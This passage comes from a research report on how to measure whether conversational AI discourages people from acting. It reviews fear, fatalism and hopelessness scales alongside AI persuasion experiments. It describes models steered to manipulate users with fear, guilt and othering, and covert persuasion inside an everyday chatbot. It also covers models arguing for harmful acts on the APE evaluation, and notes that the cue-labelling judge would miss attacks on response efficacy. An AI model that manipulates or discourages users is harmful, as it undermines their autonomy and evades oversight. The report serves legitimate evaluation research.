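Some avoidance scales could also mistake resignation for avoidance. In Witte's study of 40 students, the scale had two statements, both about not wanting to protect oneself from AIDS, and its alpha was .92. For the larger study she added a statement about not wanting to *think* about AIDS, and the alpha was .61. The students were different, so the new statement may not have caused the drop, but a drop is what one would expect if the two kinds of unwillingness are separate. Someone who thinks about a threat all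 day but sees no point in protecting himself would score as avoidant on Witte's original two statements. To distinguish resignation from avoidance, it is safer to use only the statements about thinking. Statements about habits, such as whether one avoids thoughts of cancer while sunbathing, are also unsuitable, because one conversation can't change what a person usually does.

Witte's reactance items include statements that the message was manipulative, misleading and exploitative. Someone who agrees with these statements about a chatbot may be reacting against pressure, or may only have noticed that it was manipulating them. Noticing doesn't guarantee that they resisted, so a researcher would also have to ask whether they felt angry and whether they rejected what the chatbot told them.

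### Fatalism

The best-known scale with "fatalism" in its name is the Powe Fatalism Inventory, which has 15 statements about cancer. *Beliefs, fear and awareness of women about breast cancer* describes a version in which people agree or disagree with each statement and get a point for every agreement. Its alpha was .79. Keller, Toriola and Schneider (2024), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Powe Fatalism Inventory*, tested the scale on 400 women aged 50 to 64 and found that it measures two things, which they call predetermination (six statements) and pessimism (nine). Each part had an alpha of .89. More fatalistic women were somewhat more afraid of cancer (r = .32).

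Belief in fate and pessimism can be almost unrelated. *Cancer fear and fatalism among ethnic minority women in the United Kingdom* used one Powe statement about people being meant to get cancer and another about it being too late for treatment once they have it. Answers to the two correlated at only .19. A total score that mixed the two could miss Marta, because her belief that the council had made up its mind is pessimism about a particular meeting and has nothing to do with fate.

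*Simultaneous Development of a Multidimensional Fatalism Measure in English and Spanish* (Esparza, Wiebe and Quiñones, 2014) describes a search that found 51 scales intended to measure fatalism. An analysis of 239 statements from 29 of them produced five groups: belief in fate, helplessness, personal control, luck and God's control. Another 108 statements didn't fit any group. Helplessness correlated at .48 with belief in fate but at only .05 with belief in God's control, so a religious person who leaves the outcome to God doesn't necessarily feel helpless.

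Esparza and colleagues used these groups to build a new questionnaire and tested it on 791 psychology students in Texas, most of them Hispanic. Each group has six statements rated from 1 to 5, so its score ranges from 6 to 30. *Evaluating Fatalism Among Breast Cancer Survivors in a Heterogeneous Hispanic Population*, a 2025 study, quotes a statement from the helplessness group about feeling that nothing one does will change things. This is close to fatalism as defined here, except that it concerns life in general. A chatbot could convince Marta that her speech is pointless without affecting her outlook on life. Researchers would probably have to rewrite the statements to be about floods and councils and check the questionnaire's reliability again.

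Limited evidence suggests that answers to fatalism questions can shift after people receive information. *Improving Cancer Awareness and Knowledge in Johannesburg and iLembe Districts*, a 2026 pilot study, asked people before and after an educational programme whether they agreed that there is little a person can do to lower their chances of cancer. Disagreement rose from 54.3 to 71.9 percent, and the share who were unsure fell from 12.9 to 3.3 percent. Agreement hardly changed, from 19.5 to 20.5 percent. The programme seems to have persuaded undecided people but left the number of fatalists about the same. Reporting only agreement would have missed this shift, and offering only "agree" and "disagree", as the Powe inventory does, would have made it impossible to measure the change in the undecided group.

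### Hopelessness and hope

The Beck Hopelessness Scale is the most widely used measure of hopelessness. It has 20 true-or-false statements about the future, such as that the respondent might as well give up because they can't make things better. Scores run from 0 to 20. *The Effect of Depression and Hopelessness on Suicidal Risk in Young People*, a 2025 study, treats 9 to 14 as moderate and 15 or more as severe, and reports an alpha (a measure of internal consistency) of .84. Psychologists developed the scale for clinical use, and its alpha outside clinics has ranged from .65 to .87, according to *A unidimensional short form of the Beck Hopelessness Scale (BHS-7)* (Pretorius and Padmanabhanunni, 2024). The seven-item version introduced in that paper had good internal consistency among 322 South African university students.

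Eight of the 20 statements measure loss of motivation, according to *When digital engagement meets climate concern*, a 2026 study that used the scale alongside a measure of adolescents' environmental anxiety. These eight come closest to measuring resignation, but they concern a person's whole future, and a teenager could despair about the climate while looking forward to university.

The scale's time frame is also a problem. *A Cross-Cultural Study of the Cognitive Model of Depression* describes the scale as covering beliefs over the past week, and cites a one-week test-retest reliability of .67 among psychiatric outpatients. Someone who answers literally about the past week should give much the same answers before and after a twenty-minute conversation. Researchers who want to detect immediate change have tended to use a short version. The version in *Virtual Reality and Web-Based Growth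 Mindset Interventions for Adolescent Depression* has four statements, which people rate from 0 to 3, and an alpha of .85.

Short measures can detect change within a single session, at least when people become more hopeful. Munir, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Effects and Experiences of a Digital Single-Session Behavioural Activation Based Intervention*, tested a 15- to 20-minute online exercise that helps teenagers plan enjoyable or meaningful activities. Among those who finished it, hopelessness fell (d = 0.52), while hope (d = 0.41) and feelings of control (d = 0.45) rose. Only half of the 799 who began the study completed the exercise, and there was no control group.

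A control group can considerably change how a drop in hopelessness is interpreted. *Randomized evaluation of an online single-session intervention for minority stress* reports a trial with 538 LGBTQ+ adolescents. Hopelessness fell more among those who did an interactive exercise than among those who only read information (d = −0.36), but it also fell within the information group, by a d of 0.43. Two weeks later the exercise had no advantage. If a chatbot's discouraging effect faded as quickly, it might matter a great deal for a speech a few days away but very little for a year-long campaign.

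These programmes all tried to make people more hopeful. The same questions should also detect a fall in hope, but that is an inference from studies that raised it. Researchers would also need a plan for anyone whose answers suggest hopelessness, because it is a strong predictor of suicidal thoughts.

The State Hope Scale is probably the better choice for a single conversation, since it measures how people feel at that moment. *Effects of Educational Music Therapy on State Hope for Recovery* describes the scale's six statements, which people rate from 1 to 8, and gives alphas between .82 and .95. Three statements concern agency, people's sense that they are pursuing their goals, and three concern pathways, their sense that they can find ways to reach them. The two parts resemble self-efficacy and response efficacy. *A Digital Single-Session Intervention Platform for Youth Mental Health* (Shroff,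 Roulston and colleagues, 2023) used only the agency statements with young people in San Antonio, Texas, and found a rise of 0.25 after a 30-minute session in English. But like the Beck scale, the State Hope Scale covers goals in general, so it would detect Marta's change only if the speech was one of the main things on her mind.

### Political efficacy and resignation about one issue

Political scientists' measures of efficacy beliefs suit Marta's case better than statements about sunscreen. Internal political efficacy is the belief that one can take part in politics, which Marta's chatbot attacked when it brought up her nerves. External political efficacy is the belief that those in power respond to people like oneself, which the chatbot attacked when it said councils decide in advance. Researchers also measure collective efficacy, which the climate advocacy experiment was meant to raise.

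Surveys usually measure these beliefs by asking people how far they agree with a few statements, for example that people like them have no say in what the government does. The standard sets have only two or so statements for each belief, so their reliability is often modest, but they can still detect the effects of persuasion, as they did in the research on attack adverts. Researchers wrote them for national electorates, so to measure the effect of a single conversation, it would be better to use statements that name the council and the decision. Low external efficacy isn't enough to show resignation, because some people who think officials never listen conclude that they should protest.

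Research on online privacy uses the term "digital resignation" for wanting to control what companies know about you while feeling unable to. Researchers have identified it in surveys by looking for people who agree both that they want this control and that they have come to accept having little of it. Someone who doesn't mind being tracked would agree only with the second statement. A flood researcher could similarly ask people whether they want a levee and whether they have accepted that they can't get one. Asking both questions before and after a conversation would show whether the acceptance was new.

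To detect resignation, a researcher needs separate answers about belief and action, which measures of climate hopelessness don't always provide. The Climate Change Hope Scale, which American researchers developed with secondary-school students, includes a statement that combines the two: climate change is beyond one's control, and one therefore won't bother trying to solve it. Someone who feels powerless but still goes on marches would agree with only the first half. The Canadian survey's statement about climate action covers only the belief.

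### What people do

Giving people a chance to act avoids some of the problems with questionnaires, but people fail to act for many reasons besides resignation, and random assignment deals with only some of them. In a large experiment, poor people and people who like things as they are will be about equally common in every group, so they can't create a difference between groups, though they make a real one harder to detect. Boredom and tiredness are a bigger problem because the conversation can cause them, so they may differ between groups.

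**Effortful tasks.** Vlasceanu's team had people search for numbers to get trees planted, which measures how much dull work they will do for a cause. The results showed that a long exercise beforehand can tire people out, which weakens the measure. Researchers can address this by giving the control group a conversation of the same length, or by letting people do the same search for an unrelated cause. If people who talked about floods complete fewer pages than the control group for a flood charity but just as many for a food bank, tiredness is a poor explanation for the difference.

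**Donations.** Giving money takes almost no time, which makes it a good check on results from an effortful task. But someone who gives nothing may just need the money. Researchers can give each participant the same small bonus and let them keep any part of it and donate the rest to a flood fund, an unrelated charity or both. People who are short of money may still keep it all, so the most informative result is a shift in donations from the flood fund to the other charity.

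**Declining further information.** People may turn down an article because they have had enough of the subject, but also because they are bored, know it already or find reading difficult. *Cancer Fatalism, Literacy, and Cancer Information Seeking in the American Public* found that people were less likely to look for information on cancer if they thought it could not be prevented, and also if they had low health literacy, which is the ability to understand health information. Offering a choice helps distinguish resignation from avoidance. For example, people could choose between short videos about the flood risk, what residents can do, and an unrelated topic. An avoider would probably skip both flood videos, while someone who has resigned might watch the one about the risk but see no use for the one about what residents can do.

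**Doing nothing when acting is easy.** At the end of a session, researchers could show people a finished letter to the council and two buttons of equal size, one to send it and one to discard it. Sending takes one click, so tiredness and poverty can't explain much of a decision to discard the letter. People might still discard it because they dislike the wording or are happy with the river as it is, so researchers should ask beforehand whether they want a levee. The task is more likely to miss resigned people than to count others as resigned. Someone who expects nothing from the council and will stay at home on Thursday may still click "send" because it takes so little effort.

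**Delayed follow-up.** The most convincing evidence of giving up is that a person didn't do what they had planned. Witte asked students about their behaviour six weeks after they read her message, and matched their answers using secret codes they chose, so that they stayed anonymous. Even so, 21 percent didn't return. In the trial with LGBTQ+ adolescents, about 40 percent missed the two-week survey, and more came back from the information group, perhaps because the researchers had promised them the full exercise afterwards. People who have given up on a campaign may well ignore a survey about it, and the results would then leave out the people the survey is meant to detect. Public records, such as a list of who spoke at the meeting, would avoid this problem but wouldn't show why someone missed it, so researchers should also ask.

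### Four people who stop acting

In another invented example, four of Marta's neighbours have promised to speak at a second levee meeting. Each talks for twenty minutes with the campaign's chatbot, which describes the last flood in detail and urges them to come. All four stay at home. Tomas decides that the river isn't so dangerous after all. Ines finds the subject unbearable and stops thinking about it. Leon resents the pressure and refuses to go. Grace concludes that no levee could hold back that much water, so speaking is pointless.

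| Measure (before → after) | Tomas denies | Ines avoids | Leon reacts | Grace resigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious flood (0–100) | 85 → 30 | 85 → 85 | 85 → 85 | 85 → 85 |
| Speaking would help to protect us (1–7) | 6 → 6 | 6 → 5 | 6 → 6 | 6 → 2 |
| I could give the speech (1–7) | 5 → 5 | 5 → 4 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| I want protection from floods (1–7) | 7 → 3 | 7 → 7 | 7 → 7 | 7 → 7 |
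| I would rather not think about floods (1–7) | 2 → 2 | 2 → 6 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| The chatbot tried to manipulate me (1–7, after only) | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Chance that I will speak (0–100) | 90 → 10 | 90 → 10 | 90 → 10 | 90 → 10 |

An evaluator who used only the slider in the top row would see that Tomas had changed, but Ines, Leon and Grace would all seem unaffected. Adding the bottom row would show that they had dropped their plans, but not why. Only the question about whether speaking would help distinguishes Grace from the others. An evaluator who used a slider for that belief alone would detect the change in Grace but miss what happened to the other three. The problem is therefore relying on one belief, not using a slider.

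A pooled defensiveness score would be worse, because Grace, the only one of the four who has resigned, would appear the least defensive. Averaging the final answers about avoidance and manipulation gives 4.5 for Leon, 4 for Ines, 2.5 for Tomas and 2 for Grace.

Real answers are noisier than these. If a scale's reliability stays the same on both occasions, a change in one person's score could easily be noise when it is smaller than about

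**1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability))**

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that comes to 1.9 points if the reliability is .80 and 2.6 if it is .60. Grace's fall of 4 points exceeds both figures, but Ines's fall of 1 point in the same row could be noise. This noise largely averages out over hundreds of people, so a mediocre scale can still show that a chatbot lowered a group's confidence. Deciding which individuals have resigned requires better scales or much larger changes.

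### A minimum set of measures

A workable test could use about fifteen short questions, one choice at the end of the session and one later check. The set below excludes the Powe scale because it concerns cancer, and the Beck scale because it concerns a person's whole future. Evaluators might still add a short hopelessness scale to protect participants.

| Measure | When | Reason for including it |
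|---|---|---|
| How likely and how serious the danger is | Before and straight after | A fall suggests denial, while a steady or rising score leaves resignation possible |
| Whether the action would work, and whether the person could do it | Before and straight after | A fall in either belief separates resignation from avoidance and reactance |
| For group action, whether the group could succeed and whether those in power would listen | Before and straight after | People can trust their own ability and still think the campaign is hopeless |
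| Whether the person wants the outcome | Before and straight after | Rules out people who are satisfied with how things are |
| Not wanting to think about the danger | Straight after | Identifies avoidance |
| Feeling manipulated, and being angry about it | Straight after | Identifies reactance |
| Felt fear | Straight after | Shows whether fear could have played a part, though someone who has given up may be calm |
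| Intention to take one named action, with the reason | Before and straight after | Nobody can give up an action they never planned, and the reason may be unrelated to the conversation |
| A free action for the cause and one for an unrelated cause | End of the session | Refusing only the first is hard to explain by boredom or tiredness |
| Whether the person took the named action, from records if possible | On the day, and again weeks later if the action can continue | Shows whether the effect lasted long enough to change what they did |

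## Experiments in which people talk with an AI persuader

None of the main experiments on AI persuasion tried to make people give up. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues deals most directly with fear, because the team counted how often the model appealed to fear and compared the counts with what people believed and did afterwards.

### How Google DeepMind tested manipulation

The team ran nine versions of one experiment, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the 10,101 participants talked with a model that had a goal, such as turning them against a policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues. The team calls this explicit steering. Another third talked with a model that had only the goal (non-explicit steering). The rest read flip cards that argued for one side, with no AI involved.

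| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief or preference | Support for a policy, from 0 to 100 | How to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Preference between two invented supplements, from 0 to 100 |
| Commitment in principle | Signing an anonymous petition | Asking to consult a financial adviser | Asking to consult a health adviser |
| Commitment of money | Donating part of a bonus | Investing part of a bonus in the chosen strategy | Giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

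In the policy version, a British participant might rate their support for live facial recognition by the police, discuss it with the model and then rate their support again. Participants then decided whether to sign a petition and whether to donate some of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. The researchers had invented the group and told participants so afterwards.

They counted a belief as changed if a person who already leaned the model's way or was neutral moved at least halfway from their starting score to the end of the scale (for example, from 60 to 80), or if a person who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. Everything else counted as no change, including a move away from the model's position.

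### What the conversations changed

The table shows the results for public policy, calculated from the study's counts.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Model with a goal only | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view, among people who agreed or were neutral | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Switched sides, among people who disagreed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition for the side being argued | 34% | 39% | 40% |
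| Donated to the side being argued | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Both models changed more beliefs and got more signatures than the flip cards did. The difference in donations could be due to chance. Telling the model to manipulate people did not significantly change any of the four outcomes.

The effects were largest in finance, where 49 percent of people strengthened their existing preference after talking with the manipulative model, compared with 17 percent after reading the flip cards. More people also invested their bonus after talking with the model (62 percent against 52). The model did poorly in health, where the version with only a goal strengthened fewer preferences than the flip cards did (50 percent against 58), and participants found the chatbot repetitive and not very helpful.

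The health cards also looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which made it harder for the model to outperform them. All of the study's odds ratios compare the model with flip cards that were also designed to persuade. If a test of discouragement compared a chatbot with a gloomy leaflet in the same way, the chatbot would appear to have no effect unless it discouraged people from acting more than the leaflet did.

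Indian participants were more likely than British or American participants to make commitments about policy and health, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs.

### How often the model used manipulative cues

The team used a second language model to check every reply in the policy conversations for eight cues. The model flagged at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 percent without it. The three most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning", which means portraying a group as bad outsiders.

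Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but barely changed the outcomes. Because the team randomly assigned people to the two conditions, this is fairly good evidence that adding these cues together does little for persuasion on policy. It doesn't isolate the effect of fear, since the instruction increased several cues at once, and some may have made the AI more persuasive while others made it less so.

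The researchers also had models play the participants, with varying amounts of knowledge and resistance. Cue rates were much higher in these simulated conversations, at 64.5 percent with explicit steering and 22.3 percent without. The rate was 1.9 percent when the model was told to help the simulated person decide instead of persuading them. A developer who measured propensity only in simulations could therefore get a rate twice as high as with real users. But simulations let researchers test more aggressive instructions without exposing anyone to the replies.

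The study defines an appeal to fear more narrowly than this report does. It counts only exaggerated or made-up dangers, so an accurate description of two metres of water in Marta's house would not qualify. Her chatbot's remark that councils make up their minds beforehand might count as "doubt in environment", a cue that undermines trust in other people and institutions. The remark about nervous speakers might count as "doubt in user's perception", which includes questioning someone's capabilities. But none of the eight cues covers telling people that an action won't work, so a model could repeatedly attack someone's response efficacy and still have a propensity score of zero.

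### How reliable the labels are

Akbulut and colleagues tested the judge on replies that, according to outside experts, clearly did or didn't contain a cue. The judge was right 94.8 percent of the time. It found 93.8 percent of the real cues, and 92.8 percent of the replies it flagged did contain one.

The judge did much worse on difficult cases. For each cue, the team collected up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, then asked people to label them using written definitions. The updated judge agreed with their labels on only 57.3 percent of the replies, and people confirmed 69.9 percent of those it flagged. The replies were chosen to be difficult, so the judge is probably more accurate across ordinary conversations.

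Finally, experts labelled a small number of the difficult replies. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with members of the public. The team takes the higher figure as a sign that the judge's labels are more stable than those of untrained people. But 0.15 is still very low, so the boundary between a strong argument and an appeal to fear seems unclear even to specialists.

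Random labelling mistakes would mostly make any link between fear and the outcomes look closer to zero, and would not by themselves create a negative link. Non-random mistakes could create one, for example if the judge was more likely to label fear in a heated conversation than in a friendly one.

### Why appeals to fear went with less belief change

Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. Othering and doubt in environment were associated with more belief change. None of the cues was significantly associated with signing or donating.

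The link with fear may be very weak. The two groups that talked with a model about policy included about 2,400 people, of whom about 1,300 could strengthen a view and 1,000 could switch sides. If the team pooled them all, a correlation of −0.06 would be statistically significant but would account for less than half a percent of the variation in who changed their mind. A negative link is still surprising, because fear appeals persuade people slightly on average when researchers assign them at random. It has at least four possible explanations.

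The fear appeals didn't persuade people. Exaggerating a danger may be a poor way to argue about Medicaid or farm subsidies. It also takes up space the model could have filled with facts, which other experiments have linked to larger changes in attitude.

**Fear may have made people defensive.** Participants may have noticed the exaggeration and rejected the model's other arguments too. If this happened often, people should have disliked the manipulative model more. They rated it slightly less balanced than the model given only a goal (3.50 versus 3.70 out of 5), but just as enjoyable and helpful. This is some evidence against widespread reactance, but weak evidence about fear, because most of the manipulative model's replies contained no cue.

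**The model used fear on people who were already resisting.** A persuader may keep to facts while someone agrees and turn to alarming claims once they object. The resistance would then have caused the appeals to fear, rather than the other way around. Even if the model never changed its approach, appeals to fear could turn up in more of the conversations with people who argue back, because those conversations may be longer. If each reply has a 5 percent chance of containing an appeal to fear, a conversation with three replies has a 14 percent chance of containing at least one, and a conversation with ten has a 40 percent chance.

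**The study may have missed an effect of fear.** A participant who opposes facial recognition might finish the conversation equally opposed but much more frightened, and decide that nobody can stop the technology. Their rating would not change, so the study would count fear as having failed to persuade them.

The third explanation probably accounts for at least part of the result, because it requires no unusual psychology and people who disagree with a persuader usually give it more to respond to. Differences between topics may also contribute. It is easier to alarm someone about terrorists in a railway station than about high-speed rail budgets, and people may also be harder to persuade on the more alarming topics.

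The study can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers randomly assigned the instruction to manipulate but not the appeals to fear. They asked about beliefs only before and after each conversation, so the ratings don't show whether resistance or fear came first. They also didn't measure how afraid people felt, or whether people thought political action could work. One questionnaire has "self-efficacy" in its name, but its statements are about being able to use AI products.

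The conversation logs could help test the third explanation. If participants usually objected before the first appeal to fear, their resistance would be a plausible cause of that appeal. The team intends to publish its data, which would allow others to check. No reanalysis can properly test the fourth explanation, because nobody asked the participants whether they had lost hope.

### What declining a petition can mean

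The petition might seem to make up for the missing questions, because people who have given up should be less likely to sign. But each participant saw only a petition that matched their final belief, and the study counted a signature as a success only if it supported the side being argued. Three quite different people could therefore get the same score after a model argued against facial recognition:

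| Participant | Final view | What they do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never signs petitions | Against facial recognition | Declines | No |
| Has lost hope | Against facial recognition | Declines, having meant to oppose it publicly | No |
| Rejected the model's argument | In favour of facial recognition | Signs the petition supporting it | No |

People who were willing to sign were invited to write a short statement, but the others were not asked why they had declined. Participants were also not asked beforehand whether they planned to do anything about the issue.

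The petition also partly measures belief. If everyone who started out neutral or on the persuader's side ended on its side, about 77 percent of people who talked with the manipulative model would have finished on its side, compared with 69 percent for the flip cards. Of those who finished on its side, about 52 percent signed after talking with the model and 49 percent after the flip cards. More than half of the rise in signatures would therefore come from more people agreeing with the model, rather than from people becoming more willing to act on their views.

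The published figures count signatures for only one side. Counting signatures for both sides would be more informative. If conversations with the model made people feel that politics was useless, the total number of signatures should be lower than the total for the flip cards. A lower total would show that some people had withdrawn, but it would not identify resignation as the reason, because boredom could have the same effect.

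The finance task could have detected one kind of withdrawal, since participants could keep their bonus instead of investing it. Those who talked with a model invested more often, so there was no sign that the conversations scared people out of investing altogether. But the model was promoting one fund over another, and discouraging people from investing in both would not have helped it do that.

### Changing actions without changing attitudes

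*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, in which AI models tried to get participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Each petition took the same position for every participant. To sign, participants entered their name and email address, which went to the organisation running the petition. The control group also talked with an AI model, but about a neutral subject such as recycling.

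The conversations lasted seven minutes on average and raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisations behind the petitions an extra 8 pence from their bonus, on average, and did slightly more work in a tedious clicking task that raised money for them. The increase in clicking was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out the child poverty petition.

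The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign the petition. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. In the second experiment, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

The small correlations are not conclusive evidence for Hackenburg and colleagues' description of the two kinds of effect as uncorrelated. With 15 combinations, the 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship is possible. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The correlations compare strategies, so they don't show whether the people who changed their attitudes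 were the ones who signed.

Other results are better evidence that changing attitudes and prompting action are different processes. Strategies from which people said they learned more had larger effects on attitudes (r = 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second) but not on signing (r = −0.15 and −0.16). In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes and the least effective for getting signatures. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies was the most effective for getting signatures, and helping people plan when and how they would act was second.

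Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. So for many supporters, a short conversation changed what they did without much changing what they believed. Marta's chatbot did the reverse, discouraging her from acting without much changing what she believed. The experiments don't show that discouraging action is as easy as prompting it, but they do show that attitude scores would be a poor way to find out whether it is.

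One of the eight strategies gave people evidence that individual actions lead to measurable results, which should raise response efficacy. It increased signing by somewhere between 16.2 and 20.6 points, about as much as most of the others. This is consistent with raising efficacy beliefs being one of several ways to persuade people. The study doesn't show how much signing would fall if a model attacked those beliefs, because every persuader urged people to act. None of the strategies relied on fear. The emotional one used empathy and moral outrage, and another asked people to imagine regretting not acting.

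This design could detect disengagement better than Google DeepMind's could. The neutral conversation shows how many people sign without any attempt to influence them, so a discouraging model should push the rate below that level. But if few people in the control group sign, the rate has little room to fall. The second experiment also let people choose whether 25 pence went to the petition's organisation, an independent charity evaluator or neither, which would help distinguish a loss of interest in one cause from a general unwillingness to give. After the conversations in that experiment, participants also rated how strongly they had experienced each strategy's intended effect. One strategy stressed the impact of individual actions, so those ratings could give some indication of whether a discouraging model had lowered response efficacy. However, the questions asked before the conversations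 covered things such as support for the petition, not plans to act, so a lower rate of signing wouldn't show how many people had abandoned a plan.

### Evidence from votes, donations and quizzes

Most other experiments measured attitudes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), also led by Kobi Hackenburg, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims. The study measured how much people agreed with a political statement. An agreement score can't show whether someone has stopped believing that their own vote or protest matters, so the study could not have detected resignation.

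In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models talk with people before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and argue for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than political video adverts usually do. But a supporter who came to think that the election was already lost could keep the same preference and still stay at home, which was the aim of the futility posts directed at American voters. To detect that, researchers would have to analyse people's intention to vote separately from their choice of candidate, and ideally check it against official turnout records.

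The donation experiment in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* measured real behaviour. But as explained earlier, comparing AI with professional canvassers can't show whether either discouraged people who had already planned to give.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz with cash rewards. Participants chose between two answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards one. They followed the persuader 67.5 percent of the time when it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, and 59.9 percent of the time when it was a paid human. The gap was larger when the persuader was promoting the wrong answer (45.7 against 35.4 percent).

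Every question in this quiz requires an answer, so participants cannot give up without dropping out. They also rated their confidence in each answer, which is the closest the quiz comes to measuring discouragement. A persuader who made people doubt their own judgement might lower those ratings even when they chose correctly. But losing confidence in one's own knowledge is very different from believing that nothing one does can avert a danger.

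Combining such studies can't reveal effects on disengagement that the studies didn't measure. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 people and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (a standardised difference of 0.02). The studies used models that are now old, and later experiments have found larger advantages for AI. Of the 12 estimates in the meta-analysis, ten concerned attitudes, one concerned intentions, and one, from the quiz, concerned behaviour.

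### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these experiments guaranteed a persuasive conversation or message, but in ordinary use a chatbot can only try to persuade someone when a relevant subject comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 American voters use a chatbot they had built for everyday tasks. After four weeks, it began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds. A third group received no persuasion.

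| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, and its mentions were short. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations with the first group, and 40 percent of that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. For people who encountered the chatbot's argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, still less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

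The researchers measured attitudes to basic income, opinions of the chatbot and how much people used it. They didn't measure whether anyone campaigned, signed a petition or planned to. A participant who still wanted a basic income but had decided it would never happen might have given the same answers as before. The experiment did detect mild disengagement from the chatbot itself. People exposed to the covert arguments were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they didn't send significantly fewer messages.

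An earlier pilot on the same platform is more informative on beliefs about a danger. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later. Nine weeks after the instructions ended, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

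Most of that effect came from people becoming less convinced that social media does harm. Agreement that heavy use harms young people fell by 0.18 standard deviations. Support for banning children under 16 from social media fell by only 0.05, which could be due to chance. A chatbot may change how dangerous something seems much more than it changes people's views on what to do about it, so researchers can't assume they can infer those views from perceived danger.

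The scarcity of openings is reassuring if the concern is a company steering millions of users on one political issue, but less so if the concern is discouragement. A chatbot can argue for basic income only when the economy comes up, whereas Marta brought up the levee herself, told the chatbot what she was planning to do and asked for help with it. People who ask for that kind of help may be a tiny fraction of users, but they are the ones with a plan they could abandon, and discouraging them would hardly change an average across all users.

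## Whether models produce fear messages and fit them to a person

To talk someone like Marta out of her plan, a model has to be willing to write discouraging messages and able to fit them to her. A more willing model isn't necessarily more skilled at this. Researchers can measure willingness without human participants by giving a model a task and scoring what it writes. Skill is harder to measure this way because it depends on how people react.

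### Asking models to argue for harmful things

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which measures whether a model will try to persuade someone when told to. It has 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions about cake to encouragement of kidnapping. The model under test argues for a statement over three rounds with a simulated user, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, who starts out disagreeing. GPT-4o also labels each message as an attempt to persuade or not, and a separate program identifies refusals. Whether the simulated user changes their mind doesn't affect the score.

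Every model argued for the harmless statements. On the 100 most harmful ones, which concern acts such as torture and mass murder, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user 59 times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried about 30 percent of the time. GPT-4o refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. After the researchers retrained GPT-4o on harmful examples, its refusal rate fell to at most 2 percent, from 9 to 39 percent depending on the subject.

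These figures are for particular model versions from 2024 and 2025. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), the team's post about the work, reports that Google responded to the findings and that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less likely to argue for extreme statements than earlier versions.

APE does not distinguish frightening messages from calm ones, and a judge like the one it uses might struggle to grade how frightening a message is. The judge agreed with human labels on 84 percent of messages when it only had to recognise an attempt to persuade. But when the researchers told GPT-4o to write at one of 100 levels of persuasive strength, the judge identified the right level only 2 percent of the time.

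The published results all come from models arguing that the user should adopt a belief. Discouragement can also be stated as a belief, such as "nothing residents do will stop the flood," and researchers can add their own statements to APE. The test could then show whether a model will argue for fatalism on request, but not whether it discourages people who have only asked for help with a speech.

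### Where fear fits among the tactics

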